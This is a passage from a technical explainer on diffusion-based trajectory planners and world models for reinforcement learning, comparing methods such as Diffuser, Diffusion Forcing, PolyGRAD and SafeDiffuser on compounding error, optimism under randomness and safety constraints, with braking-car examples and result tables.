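3. Estimate the noise, remove part of it and add a little fresh noise.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at lower and lower noise levels, down to level 0.
5. Execute the first action, measure the new state and plan again.

On its own, this produces a typical plan from the training data, which may not be a good one. Diffuser therefore trains a second network, J, to estimate a plan's total reward. If an ordinary denoising step draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance Σ, **guidance** moves the mean to

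μ + αΣ∇J(μ),

which is a small step in the direction that raises the estimated reward. The constant α sets the strength. Diffuser's plans ranged from 32 steps for simulated walking and running robots to 384 steps for the largest maze.

### How short windows produce long plans

Diffuser's network slides small filters along the time axis, so in each denoising call a column depends only on nearby columns. One call can make neighbouring states consistent, but coordinating the two ends of a long plan takes repeated calls. If information travels four steps in each direction per call, it can travel 80 steps in 20 calls.

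Short windows also let the planner join pieces of different recordings. In *Is Conditional Generative Modeling all you need for Decision-Making?*, Ajay, Du and colleagues (2022) trained their own diffusion planner on 500 trajectories from point A to point B and 500 from B to C. When they asked it to go from A to C, it generated nearly straight routes through B, although no recording covered the full trip.

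A plan that joins two recorded trips can look plausible but be physically impossible. Suppose the robot arrives at full speed in every recorded trip to B and starts at rest in every recorded trip from B. A plan that combines two such trips has to slow the robot to a stop somewhere. If the network spreads this slowdown over several steps, each transition can look almost right even though no motor could produce it.

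### Which part of compounding error disappears

As described earlier, prediction error compounds because errors propagate from step to step and because the model receives inputs unlike its training data. A diffusion planner doesn't repeatedly call a model to predict each state from the last. It still runs on its own output while denoising, but the number of calls depends on the number of noise levels, not the length of the plan. Each call also processes the whole plan at a noise level that occurred in training, so it may be able to correct earlier mistakes.

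But errors can still propagate when the plan meets the world. Let δ be the largest difference between a planned next state and the state the real system would reach from the same planned state with the same action. If the car executes the planned actions without replanning, the gap e(h) between plan and reality satisfies

e(h+1) ≤ L·e(h) + δ,

where L now describes the real system. This has the same form as the recursion for a one-step model. With δ = 0.01 and L = 1.1, the bound after fifty steps is again 11.6. A plan in which the car loses 0.80 m/s per step, when the brakes can only manage 0.75, ends with the same position error of 1.56 m, whether a network generated it in one piece or step by step.

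Training on whole trajectories can reduce δ, or at least keep small errors from all being in the same direction. No recorded car stops from 20 m/s in 25 m, so a network that processes the whole plan could detect that such a stop is unrealistic, while one that processes short windows has only an error of 0.05 m/s to detect.

*Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* reports good returns for Diffuser. It also tests the trained network as an ordinary dynamics model inside MPPI, a planner that samples many action sequences and favours those with high predicted reward. This combination did no better than random actions. Diffuser's success therefore came from generating plans similar to its training data, not from accurately predicting the effects of arbitrary actions.

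In *Diffusion Forcing*, Chen, Marti Monso and colleagues (2024) found a related problem in mazes. When they executed Diffuser's generated actions directly, the agent strayed far from the generated states and the reward fell sharply. Diffuser's own maze code discards those actions and uses a hand-designed controller to follow the planned positions.

A planner that stays close to the data is less likely to choose an unfamiliar action whose result the model gets wrong. This helps less when the current situation is unfamiliar. Suppose all recordings come from the cautious driver, who never presses the pedal more than halfway and so needs 50 m to stop from 20 m/s. If the car is travelling at that speed and is already 30 m from the barrier, no recorded way of braking will stop it in time. Guidance towards a collision-free plan can then succeed only by producing braking that is not in the recordings,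 which may be full braking or a deceleration that the car cannot achieve.

### Inferring actions from planned states

Decision Diffuser (Ajay et al.) generates only states. A separate **inverse dynamics model** then infers the action from each pair of consecutive states. Actions such as motor torques can change abruptly from one step to the next, which makes them harder to generate than the smoother states.

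To test this explanation, Ajay and colleagues had a simulated gripper push a block to a target. When the actions were changes in the gripper's position, Decision Diffuser succeeded in 87.8 percent of trials and a version that also generated the actions succeeded in 87.3 percent. When the actions were torques, Decision Diffuser succeeded in 84.7 percent and the other version in 71.8 percent.

An inverse model always returns an action, even if no action could produce the planned transition. If a plan has the car slowing from 20 to 19 m/s in a tenth of a second, the inverse model will probably return full braking, which slows the car only to 19.25 m/s. Ajay and colleagues warn that the model can return the wrong action for pairs of states unlike those in the data, which are most likely to occur where a plan joins two recordings.

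*ASTRO* (2025), a method for joining recorded trajectories into new training data, measures this problem. It compares joins made with an inverse model against joins made with a sequence model. The sequence model reduced the squared error of the actions by 37.6 percent and dynamics violations by 29.3 percent. ASTRO also rolls out the actions step by step, which whole-trajectory generation was supposed to replace, and feeds the deviation back to the diffusion model. This lowered violations to 5.3 percent. The squared distance between the target state and the state actually reached was 0.70 with the inverse model, 0.45 with the sequence model and 0.35 with ASTRO.

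*State-Covering Trajectory Stitching for Diffusion Planners* (2025) uses Dynamic MSE to measure how far each generated transition departs from the true dynamics. In a large simulated maze, a second round of diffusion around each join between trajectories substantially reduced this error. The planner trained on the resulting data performed about equally well with and without replanning, which suggests that its plans were reliable. However, those plans consisted of subgoals for a lower-level controller, so the result doesn't show that a fixed list of actions would have worked.

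Driving systems often use a conventional controller to find actions. *PC-Diffuser* (2026) generates a path of future positions and tracks it through a simple vehicle model to get a sequence of steering and acceleration commands that the vehicle can follow. It avoids generating the commands directly because the predicted path would then depend on applying each command to the result of the previous one, which can bring back compounding error.

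Replanning limits the damage from a bad transition, but diffusion is slow. Decision Diffuser took 1.26 seconds per action with 100 denoising steps, and a car at 20 m/s travels 25 m in that time. Starting from a partly noised copy of the previous plan cut this to 0.21 seconds with minimal loss of performance, and to 0.06 seconds with a loss of less than 20 percent.

### Predicting a plan one element at a time

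The Trajectory Transformer models whole trajectories but still feeds its predictions back in. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem*, Janner, Li and Levine (2021) divided the range of every state variable, action and reward into bins, and used teacher forcing to train a transformer to predict one bin at a time, as a language model predicts words. For a robot arm with 15 state variables and 5 motors, each time step takes 21 predictions, including one for the reward, so a 100-step plan takes 2,100, each depending on those before it.

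The planner chooses actions with **beam search**. It extends a limited number of partial plans by one step, keeps those with the highest total of predicted reward so far and estimated future reward, and repeats.

This design's predictions for a simulated humanoid were visually indistinguishable from real movement after 100 steps, even though it would be expected to suffer badly from compounding error. An ensemble of ordinary one-step models stayed accurate for a few dozen steps at most, despite a search over its size and number of layers. Janner, Li and Levine also tested a transformer whose context reached back only one time step. It predicted about as well as the original when the full state was visible, but the longer context mattered more when half of the state variables were hidden at random.

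The main advantage therefore came from the architecture and the form of the output. The ensemble predicted a separate bell curve for each state variable, while the transformer could represent distributions of almost any shape, including links between variables. As Jiang's argument suggests, if a model can match the true distribution closely, its errors need not grow explosively, even if it predicts one step at a time. In these tests, the model generated the actions itself after training on a single policy, so the results don't show that it could predict the effects of unfamiliar actions.

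The bins limit precision, and their placement can greatly affect performance. On one dataset from a two-legged runner, the score was 41 with bins of equal width and 95 with bins containing equal numbers of data points. Choosing an action could also take several seconds.

### Giving every step its own noise level

Diffusion Forcing combines the two approaches. Diffuser gives all the steps of a plan the same noise level, whereas next-step prediction with teacher forcing amounts to having no noise on the past and complete noise on the next step. Chen and colleagues draw a separate random level for every step during training, so the network learns to handle any combination. Its loss for a sequence of T steps is

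Σ_{t=1}^{T} ‖ε_t − ε_θ(z_{t−1}, x_t, k_t)‖²,

where x_t is step t with noise of level k_t, and z_{t−1} is a recurrent network's summary of the earlier noisy steps.

After training, the user can choose the order in which noise disappears. A plan of three steps might go through these noise levels:

| Stage | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 0% | 50% | 100% |
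| 2 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The plan's early steps become definite while its later steps are still vague. This suits a random environment, where uncertainty about an early step should make later steps more uncertain.

Long sequences still require the network to build on its own output. Chen and colleagues reduce the resulting error by labelling the frames already generated as slightly noisy, so the network treats them as approximate, as it learned to do in training. On videos of two computer games, this kept rollouts stable for 1,000 frames, far beyond the training length. The same recurrent network diverged quickly when trained with teacher forcing or with equal noise on all frames. The version with equal noise also produced jumps between frames within its training length. However, it could use only earlier frames, while Diffuser's own network also uses later ones and might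 have done better.

In six maze tasks, Diffusion Forcing earned more reward than Diffuser, and its generated actions worked without a hand-made controller. A real robot arm trained with the method swapped two pieces of fruit in 80 percent of trials, and in 76 percent when there were visual distractions or a camera was covered. Under the same disturbances, a diffusion model that predicted one frame at a time succeeded in 48 percent of trials because it treated the disturbed images as accurate.

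### Plans that count on good luck

In a random environment, a generated plan includes the outcomes of chance events as well as the actions. Asking the model for a high-return plan can therefore select for lucky outcomes.

Suppose a driver behind a slow lorry can either wait, for a return of 0, or overtake on a blind bend. Overtaking succeeds nine times in ten, for a return of 1, and otherwise ends in a crash, for a return of −10. Its average return is −0.1, so waiting is better. But in every recorded drive with a return of 1, the driver overtakes and doesn't crash, so a model conditioned on a return of 1 will always plan to overtake and predict an empty road.

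Decision Diffuser asks for high returns in this way. Training labels each trajectory with its return y and removes the label a quarter of the time, so the network learns to estimate noise both with y and without it. The planner then requests the highest return and uses

ε̂ = ε_θ(x_k) + ω·[ε_θ(x_k, y) − ε_θ(x_k)],

with ω between 1.2 and 1.8, which exaggerates the difference that the label makes.

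Guidance by a reward estimate is also optimistic. The usual derivation multiplies a trajectory's probability by the exponential of its total reward. If half of the recorded drivers overtook, ideal guidance of this kind would produce successful overtaking in 71 percent of plans, waiting in 29 percent, and a crash in only about one in a million, although one in ten real attempts to overtake ends in a crash.

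Ajay and colleagues tested the effect of randomness by sometimes replacing the block-pushing robot's action with a random one. They collected new training data for each level of randomness. The table gives success rates, with conservative Q-learning (CQL) as a method that generates no trajectories:

| Random actions | Decision Diffuser | Diffuser | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.7% | 72.4% | 73.2% |
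| 5% | 77.3% | 63.2% | 61.8% |
| 10% | 53.2% | 52.3% | 51.2% |
| 15% | 41.3% | 41.6% | 42.2% |

CQL's success rate also fell by 31 points, so much of the drop probably comes from the task becoming harder. Decision Diffuser's loss of its whole lead is more informative. Ajay and colleagues attribute it to conditioning on the return. *Bayesian Flow Networks for Offline Trajectory Planning* (2026) describes the same experiment as showing that inverse dynamics helps only when the environment is close to deterministic. Decision Diffuser differs from Diffuser in both return conditioning and inverse dynamics, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

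Diffusion Forcing offers a partial remedy, Monte Carlo Guidance. Before adjusting the next action, the planner samples many possible futures and averages their guidance. In the overtaking example, if the model predicts crashes at their true rate, about a tenth of the futures sampled after the decision to overtake would contain a crash. Without this averaging, Diffusion Forcing performed worse in the mazes but remained competitive.

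### Six thousand planners compared

The planners above differ in so many ways that their scores don't show which choices matter. Lu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?*, trained more than 6,000 diffusion models to find out. They searched for the best overall design, then changed one component at a time.

Generating states and inferring the actions was clearly better on a simulated kitchen robot and on a four-legged robot in a maze, but made little difference for a point moving through a maze. A transformer did better than the usual convolutional network on eight of nine tasks. In the kitchen, the transformer attended most to states about 25 environment steps away, so good planning does not require the short windows that explain how Diffuser works, and they may even make it worse. Adding layers did not always improve performance.

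Leaving several environment steps between planned states helped on almost every task. A plan with the same number of states then covers more time, but a violation between two of those states, such as a car running a red light, can go undetected.

The resulting planner, Diffusion Veteran, had the following average scores, alongside results that Lu and colleagues took from the literature:

| Method | Kitchen | AntMaze | Maze2D |
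|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser | 54.1 | 13.3 | 119.5 |
| Decision Diffuser | 65.8 | 3.0 | not reported |
| Diffusion Q-learning, no planning | 60.3 | 80.5 | 159.8 |
| Diffusion Veteran | 83.8 | 83.2 | 163.6 |

The early diffusion planners nearly always failed in AntMaze, where a legged robot has to reach a distant goal, and better design choices fixed most of these failures. But Diffusion Q-learning, which generates only the current action, scored nearly as well in both mazes and beat all the planners on simple running tasks. High scores are therefore weak evidence that a planner predicts the future accurately. Lu and colleagues measured only return and list safety as a question for later work.

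### Choosing among plans, and looking far enough ahead

Lu and colleagues also found that guidance was often unnecessary. Generating many plans without guidance and executing the one with the highest estimated value worked best overall, except in the kitchen tasks, where most of the recorded behaviour was poor.

Choosing the plan with the highest estimated value can favour the model's mistakes. *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies* (2026) points out that the value estimate doesn't measure whether the robot can carry out the first step of a plan. Suppose one plan in fifty contains an impossible burst of braking that makes it look better than all the others. A planner that generates a single plan will execute such a plan 2 percent of the time, but one that picks the best of fifty will do so 64 percent of the time. The paper therefore treats feasibility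 as a separate signal from value.

*Resisting Stochastic Risks in Diffusion Planners with the Trajectory Aggregation Tree* (2024) merges many sampled plans into a tree instead of picking a single plan. It then acts on the branches with the most support, so one strange sample has little influence. This improved every diffusion planner tested, but it would not help if most of the samples shared the same error.

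Choosing a new plan at every step can also cause a collision, even when each plan is safe by itself. *SanD-Planner* (2026) describes a robot approaching a pillar that it could pass on either side. The best-scoring plan went left at one step and right at the next, and the robot kept changing direction until it hit the pillar. Giving the model information about its previous plan made its choices more consistent and improved performance.

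A short plan may also end before the danger appears. A car 27 m from the barrier and travelling at 20 m/s would still be 7 m away after a ten-step, one-second plan without braking. Guidance based only on rewards within the plan would not favour braking, even though the car must brake immediately. *Advantage-Guided Diffusion for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Foffano, Eriksson and colleagues, 2026) instead guides short plans with the **advantage**, an estimate of how much better an action is than the policy's average choice, including its effects after the plan ends. On simulated robots, this improved learning speed and final return over guidance by reward alone, in some cases by a factor of two. The generated trajectories are training data for a separate policy, so they also have to reflect what that policy would do.

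## Using trajectory generators to simulate a given policy

A diffusion planner can choose its own actions, but an algorithm that trains a separate policy needs predictions of what would happen with that policy in control. With a one-step model, the policy chooses a pedal pressure based on the car's predicted position, the model predicts the next position, and the process repeats. A whole-trajectory model generates all the positions together, but the policy can't choose the tenth pedal pressure without the tenth position, which depends on the first nine pressures.

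A generator trained on a cautious driver's recordings reproduces that driver's behavior, so it predicts that drives will end safely even when the policy being trained would brake too late. One fix is to give the model the controller's settings, as Lambert and colleagues did, but this is impractical for a large neural-network policy.

### Leaving out the policy's later actions

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion World Model*, largely avoid the problem. Their model takes a state, one action and a target return, and generates the next seven states and their rewards together. It generates no further actions. The training algorithm uses these predictions to estimate Q(s, a), the total discounted reward expected after taking action a in state s and then following the policy π:

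Q̂(s_t, a_t) = r̂_t + γ·r̂_{t+1} + … + γ^(H−1)·r̂_{t+H−1} + γ^H · Q(ŝ_{t+H}, π(ŝ_{t+H})).

Hats mark generated values and estimates. The policy affects only the last term. The earlier rewards come from behaviour like that in the recordings, steered towards a target return that is usually higher than any in the data. Ding and colleagues argue that staying close to recorded behaviour protects the estimate from large errors, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents the method as a general way to learn from fixed datasets.

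The same feature makes the model unsuitable for estimating a policy's safety costs. If the car is 30 m from the barrier and the first action is to keep going, the model may generate hard braking next because recorded drivers braked there, even if the policy would not. The target return also favors lucky outcomes, as it did for the driver overtaking on a blind bend.

### What the 44 percent gain compares

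The often repeated 44 percent gain of Diffusion World Model over one-step models is a gain in return, not in prediction accuracy. Ding and colleagues trained policies on nine D4RL datasets from three simulated robots. They combined each model with three learning algorithms: TD3+BC and IQL, which are standard methods for fixed data, and PQL, which penalises uncertain predictions. A score of 1 means expert performance:

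| Algorithm | No dynamics model | One-step model | Diffusion World Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 0.693 | 0.368 | 0.679 |
| IQL | 0.601 | 0.432 | 0.641 |
| PQL | not reported | 0.537 | 0.610 |
| Average of the three | not reported | 0.446 | 0.643 |

The 44 percent comes from the last row. The gain was 14 percent with PQL and 85 percent with TD3+BC. But adding the one-step model had nearly halved TD3+BC's return, and the diffusion model only restored it to about its level without a model.

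The one-step baseline was a single network that predicts a normal distribution for each state variable, whereas methods such as MOPO use an ensemble. The baseline's rollouts also followed the policy's own actions, which can lead away from the data. Ding and colleagues picked the best of three target returns for each dataset, a setting the one-step model doesn't have.

Compounding error cannot explain the whole gap. At a horizon of 1, neither model feeds its predictions back in, so error cannot compound. Yet at that horizon, a version of the diffusion model trained on 32-step sequences averaged 0.47 with TD3+BC, compared with 0.37 for the one-step model at its best horizons. The diffusion model averaged 0.58 at a horizon of 31, so about half of its advantage was present at a horizon of 1.

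A closer comparison replaced the diffusion model with a transformer that predicts step by step and, like the diffusion model, is given only the first action. The average score with TD3+BC and IQL was 0.48 for the transformer and 0.66 for the diffusion model. In this comparison the two models no longer differ in whose actions they simulate, although the transformer used a fixed target return for each robot.

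Ding and colleagues compared prediction error with the one-step model on only one dataset, from a simulated walker. The table gives the squared error of the predicted states:

| Steps ahead | One-step model | Diffusion World Model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| 7 | 1.49 | 0.51 |

The one-step model received the recorded action at every step, while the diffusion model received only the first. The diffusion model could still do better at longer range because the recorded behaviour was predictable. Its low error therefore shows that it can forecast what the recorded walker did, but doesn't show whether it can forecast the results of different actions.

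Returns with the model trained on 32-step sequences hardly changed between horizons of 7 and 31, but this does not show that its predictions stayed accurate. Across the nine datasets, its squared error averaged 5.07 over its whole range, while that of the model trained on 8-step sequences averaged 0.87 over its own range.

Training the policy with the diffusion model took about 5 hours for 200,000 updates on a V100 graphics processor, compared with 38 minutes with the one-step model and 33 minutes without a model. Applying a diffusion model one step at a time would have been slower still, taking 0.198 seconds instead of 0.031 to generate a batch of seven-step trajectories. The finished policy acts without the model, so the model doesn't slow down the robot.

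### Adjusting the actions as the states take shape

PolyGRAD, which Rigter, Yamada and Posner (2023) introduced in *World Models via Policy-Guided Trajectory Diffusion*, lets states and actions settle together. Rigter and colleagues trained a network to remove noise from a sequence of states and rewards, given the actions. Generating a trajectory takes 128 rounds of denoising, which differ from Diffuser's in how they treat the actions. In each round, PolyGRAD uses the estimated noise to calculate a preview of the finished states, and pushes each action towards what the policy would do in the previewed state. The push changes an action a to

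a + δ · ∇_a log π(a | ŝ) + a little fresh noise,

where ŝ is the previewed state and δ sets the strength of the push. For a policy that draws its actions from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gradient is (μ − a)/σ². Suppose the policy's mean pedal pressure at the previewed position is 0.9, with σ = 0.2, and the current pressure is 0.4. With δ = 0.01, the push raises the pressure by 0.01 × 0.5/0.04 = 0.125. The next preview then shows a slightly slower car, for which the policy may prefer a slightly different pressure.

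Resampling all the actions from the policy in every round is simpler but worked very poorly. The new actions change the predicted states, and the policy would have acted differently in those states, so the final actions do not match the final states.

### Whether the generated actions match the policy

Rigter and colleagues adjust δ automatically. They divide each action's distance from the policy's mean by σ. If the actions match the policy, the results have a standard deviation of 1. They raise δ when the standard deviation is above 1, because the actions are too spread out, and lower it when the standard deviation is below 1.

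On 50-step trajectories of a simulated walker, the generated actions closely followed the policy's distribution when σ was at least 0.1, but began to deviate below that. One reason may be that, under the formula, the gradient at a given distance from the mean is a hundred times as large at σ = 0.02 as at σ = 0.2, so the push can easily overshoot. Rigter and colleagues kept σ at 0.1 or above when training policies. They also had to change the policy slowly, because large updates could produce the wrong actions and make training collapse.

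This is a problem for safety because engineers usually want a safety-critical controller to act predictably. A controller that always brakes fully at 26 m is deterministic, and PolyGRAD simulates deterministic policies worst.

The comparison also pools actions from all states. If one generated state in a hundred lies in the last second before the barrier, the actions there could be badly wrong without visibly changing the overall distribution. The overall spread can also be correct when the distribution is wrong. PolyGRAD normally limits actions to within three standard deviations of the policy's mean. When Rigter and colleagues removed this limit, the spread stayed correct but extreme actions became too common.

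### Prediction error over 10 to 200 steps

Rigter and colleagues also tested whether generating a trajectory all at once reduces long-horizon error. They trained several models on the same million transitions from each of three simulated robots. They generated trajectories from 500 starting states and replayed the actions in the simulator to see where the robots went.

When trained on 10-step trajectories, PolyGRAD had the lowest error on the walker and the second-lowest on the other two robots, behind a diffusion model that predicts one step at a time. When trained on 50 or 200 steps, PolyGRAD was less accurate and compared less well with the other models. At 200 steps, it did about as well as a step-by-step transformer with the same architecture as PolyGRAD's denoising network.

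Whole-trajectory generation therefore showed no advantage at the horizons where compounding error should hurt step-by-step models most. The step-by-step diffusion model was the slowest but usually the most accurate, which suggests that a good enough one-step model can remain accurate over long rollouts on these robots. However, Rigter and colleagues chose when to stop training each model by its error at five steps, which may not give the best model for 200 steps.

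Lower prediction error did not always lead to higher returns either. With 10-step trajectories, PolyGRAD trained better policies than three standard algorithms that use no dynamics model. But Dreamer-v3, an agent that learns inside a recurrent latent model, learned faster and reached higher returns despite larger prediction errors. Rigter and colleagues suggest that Dreamer-v3 may benefit from passing gradients through its model when it updates the policy. Training with PolyGRAD for a million environment steps took 54 hours on one GPU.

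### Steering recorded behaviour towards the policy

Jackson, Matthews and colleagues (2024) use a similar push in *Policy-Guided Diffusion* to learn from a fixed dataset. Their diffusion model learns to generate trajectories of states, actions and rewards like those in the dataset. During denoising, they move the actions towards the policy's choices, and the model adjusts the rest of the trajectory to fit.

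To simulate the policy exactly, one would reweight each trajectory τ by how much more likely the policy is to take its actions than the policy that collected the data:

p_π(τ) = p_data(τ) · Π π(a|s)/π_data(a|s).

Usually nobody knows π_data, so Jackson and colleagues leave it out and aim for

p_data(τ) · [Π π(a|s)]^λ,

where λ sets the strength of the guidance. A trajectory now has to be plausible for both the recorded behaviour and the policy. Suppose recorded drivers brake fully 10 percent of the time and press the pedal halfway otherwise, while the policy does the reverse. With λ = 1, the two options get equal weight (0.1 × 0.9 and 0.9 × 0.1), so only half of the generated drives show full braking, instead of 90 percent. Setting λ = 2 gives the right answer here, but the right value depends on the unknown π_data.

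Jackson and colleagues consider the pull towards the data useful because it keeps trajectories where the model is reliable. But this target distribution can also make hazards look rarer than they are. Suppose a pedestrian steps out in half of all drives, and the policy always brakes for pedestrians and only for pedestrians. If recorded drivers braked for one pedestrian in ten and never on an empty road, the weights at λ = 1 are 0.05 for drives with a pedestrian and 0.5 for drives without. A pedestrian would then appear in only one generated drive in eleven. The method only approximates this distribution, because it guides the actions and not the states, so the size of the distortion in practice is unknown.

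In the paper's error test, which used three policies and models trained on a single dataset from a two-legged runner, policy-guided diffusion had clearly lower error over 16 steps than an ensemble of one-step models. The ensemble's error rose sharply for the two policies least like the recorded one, while the diffusion model's error stayed about the same. With λ = 1, the generated actions were also about as probable under each policy, on average, as actions drawn from it. This is a weak check, because actions bunched around the policy's mean can score as well as properly varied ones.

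Jackson and colleagues compared returns from training on their synthetic trajectories with returns from training on the real data, but not with returns from training on one-step rollouts. Across nine robot datasets, guided trajectories raised the average score of TD3+BC from 44.5 to 49.5, the reported 11.2 percent gain. Three quarters of that gain came from one dataset, on which the score rose from 58.6 to 91.9. With IQL, the average rose only from 46.9 to 47.9. Without guidance, synthetic data lowered the TD3+BC average to 41.1, so guiding the trajectories towards the policy mattered. Each trajectory took 256 denoising steps, and using more steps reduced the error little.

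### Giving more weight to valuable trajectories

Foffano and colleagues build on PolyGRAD. They keep its push on the actions and add a push on the states towards trajectories with a high estimated advantage. They tried two ways of weighting a trajectory whose steps have advantages A₁ to A_H:

- exponential: e^(A₁ + … + A_H);
- sigmoid: the product of 1/(1 + e^(−A_t)) over all steps.

The exponential version is more sensitive to errors in the advantage estimates. If the learner estimates an action's advantage as 10 when it is really 5, the exponential weight becomes 148 times as large, while the sigmoid weight rises by less than 1 percent.

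The table gives final returns on four simulated robots after 1.5 million steps, with PPO as a standard algorithm that uses no dynamics model:

| Method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential advantage | 3,329 | 4,865 | 3,794 | −3.90 |
| Sigmoid advantage | 3,268 | 4,642 | 3,845 | −3.87 |
| Reward guidance | 3,354 | 4,188 | 3,778 | −3.96 |
| PolyGRAD | 3,347 | 3,879 | 3,489 | −4.48 |
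| PPO | 2,999 | 2,408 | 1,894 | −5.17 |

Returns doubled only when compared with algorithms that use no dynamics model. The largest gain over reward guidance was 16 percent, on HalfCheetah, and on Hopper both versions did slightly worse than plain PolyGRAD. Foffano and colleagues don't report prediction errors or compare the method with a step-by-step world model, and they name generation time as its key limitation.

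They prove that the weighted trajectories follow a policy at least as good as the current one. This helps learning, but the weighting deliberately makes the trajectories differ from those the current policy would produce. Suppose the current policy brakes too late half the time, with an advantage of −1 for braking late and +1 for braking on time. Exponential weighting would reduce late braking to 12 percent of the generated drives, so an engineer who counted crashes in them would find about a quarter of the crashes the policy would actually cause.

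## Keeping generated trajectories within safety constraints

A planner can also steer a generated trajectory away from forbidden states. Researchers often call the result "safe", which can mean any of three things:

- The planned states satisfy the constraint: no planned position lies beyond the barrier.
- The plan obeys the dynamics: the car can really make every planned transition.
- The executed path satisfies the constraint: the real car does not hit the barrier.

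In a deterministic system, a plan leads to a safe executed path if it is safe at every moment and obeys the dynamics exactly. The braking car's original plan meets only the first condition. Every planned position is short of the barrier, but the real brakes are too weak to follow the plan. Many methods guarantee only that the planned states are safe.

### Control barrier functions

A **control barrier function** h assigns a number to each state, with h ≥ 0 for safe states. It must also be possible, from any safe state, to choose an action that stops h from falling too fast. In discrete time, the usual condition is

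h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(current state), with 0 < γ ≤ 1.

(This γ is not the discount factor.) If h starts at or above zero and every action meets the condition, h never becomes negative.

For the braking car, the distance d to the barrier would not work as h. One metre from the barrier at 20 m/s, d is still positive, but no action can prevent a crash. A function that does work is

h = d − v²/(2 × 7.5),

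the distance that would be left over after full braking. Full braking keeps h constant, so the car always has an allowed action. At 20 m/s, each tenth of a second without braking lowers h by 2 m. With γ = 0.1, the car may therefore coast only while h is at least 20 m, which means it must start slowing about 47 m from the barrier. With γ = 0.5, it can wait until about 31 m.

This guarantee depends on an accurate estimate of the braking deceleration. At 20 m/s and 26 m from the barrier, the true h is −0.7 m, so a crash is already unavoidable. The learned deceleration of 8 m/s² gives an h of +1 m, so the constraint wrongly appears to be satisfied.

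### Barrier functions in denoising time

A barrier function normally limits how a system's state changes over time. *SafeDiffuser* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses one to limit how each planned state changes from one denoising step to the next. The initial noise usually violates the constraint, so the aim is to reach a safe plan before denoising ends.

Each denoising step goes like this:

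1. The diffusion model proposes a change Δ_k to each planned state p_k.
2. A solver finds the changes u_k that are closest to the proposals and meet the barrier condition.
3. The planner applies these changes and moves on to the next denoising step.

The solver's task is a quadratic program, a problem with a squared objective and linear constraints:

minimise Σ_k ‖u_k − Δ_k‖²

subject to ∇h(p_k) · u_k + c · (h(p_k) − m) ≥ 0 for every k.

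The constant c sets how quickly an unsafe state must return to the safe region, and m is a small margin inside that region. If each state has only one constraint, the solution is a simple formula. The planner keeps the proposed change if it meets the condition, and otherwise adds just enough correction in the direction that raises h to meet it.

This program does not model the robot's brakes or motors. It can move a planned state any distance in any direction, so it can make the planned states safe and still produce a plan that a robot could not follow. It also checks safety only at the planned moments, and Xiao and colleagues leave the time between them to a lower-level controller.

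### A state that starts at −0.5

Suppose the constraint is x ≥ 0, a planned state starts at x = −0.5, and the diffusion model alone would leave it there. With h = x, c = 0.1 and no margin, the program closes 10 percent of the remaining gap at each step, so the state approaches the boundary but never reaches it. The state moves to −0.45, then −0.405, and is at −0.0026 after 50 steps. After 256 steps it is still about a trillionth below zero.

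In the first version of the paper, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023) used no margin, and their proof relied on the random noise in denoising. At each step, a state near the boundary has some probability p of jumping across it into the safe region, and the barrier condition then keeps it there. They concluded that the plan ends up safe with "almost probability 1".

That is weaker than it sounds. With p = 0.1 and 50 steps left, a state has a 0.5 percent chance of never crossing. If 100 states start outside and jump independently, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one stays outside. Diffusion models also usually add less noise towards the end, which makes late jumps less likely. The safety scores in the 2023 maze tests were slightly negative, by less than a millionth. Xiao and colleagues suggested numerical errors or sampling effects as the cause, but a state that only approaches the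 boundary would also score slightly below zero.

The 2025 version adds the margin, so that states head for a point slightly inside the safe region. After n steps, the example state is at

x = m − (m + 0.5) × 0.9ⁿ.

With a margin of m = 0.01, h crosses zero at step 38 and reaches 0.007 by step 50. The smallest margin that works within 50 steps is 0.0026. The finite-time guarantee therefore holds only if the margin is large enough for the starting violation, the rate c and the number of steps left. The quadratic program must also have a solution at every step, and the steps must be small enough for the linear approximation of h to hold.

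### Local traps

Xiao and colleagues call the version with a constant margin the robust-safe diffuser. In this version, a planned state that is already safe can't pass through an obstacle in later denoising steps, so it gets stuck at the obstacle's edge if the rest of the plan settles on the other side. They call this a **local trap** and define it as a planned state that lies exactly on the boundary and is more than a set distance from the state before it. A real robot may be unable to make that jump, so a correction that makes the planned states safe can also make the plan violate the robot's dynamics.

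The relaxed-safe diffuser is one of two variants that give the states more freedom early on. It lets the program violate the condition at a penalty, but removes this option for the final steps, which must then correct any remaining violation. If a state is still at −0.5 with ten steps left, closing 10 percent of the gap per step would require a margin of 0.27, while closing half would require only 0.0005.

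The time-varying-safe diffuser instead moves the boundary, which begins at or below the state's starting value and rises to zero by the last step. For the state at −0.5, the boundary could rise by 0.01 per step for 50 steps. A state that stays on or above this boundary ends up safe without any extra margin.

Xiao and colleagues recommend the robust version when every obstacle is convex and any overlapping obstacles form a convex shape together, because traps do not occur in that case. If the shapes are hard to classify, they suggest running all three versions and choosing a plan without traps.

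### What SafeDiffuser achieved

The maze tests added obstacles that the training data did not respect. In the table, a negative safety score means a violation. Truncation simply moves offending states to the boundary, and gradient guidance nudges the plan towards safety. "Formula" marks versions that use the simple solution instead of a general solver:

| Method | Simple obstacle | Complex obstacle | Task score | Seconds per denoising step | Plans with a trap |
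|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser | −0.983 | −0.894 | 1.60 | 0.006 | not reported |
| Truncation | just below 0 | −0.759 | 1.58 | 0.024 | not reported |
| Gradient guidance | −0.789 | −0.979 | 0.38 | 0.053 | not reported |
| Robust | 0.010 | 0.010 | 1.52 | 0.106 | 100% |
| Robust, formula | 0.010 | 0.010 | 1.54 | 0.007 | 100% |
| Relaxed, formula | 0.010 | 0.010 | 1.54 | 0.007 | 36% |
| Time-varying, formula | 0.003 | 0.003 | 1.59 | 0.007 | 48% |

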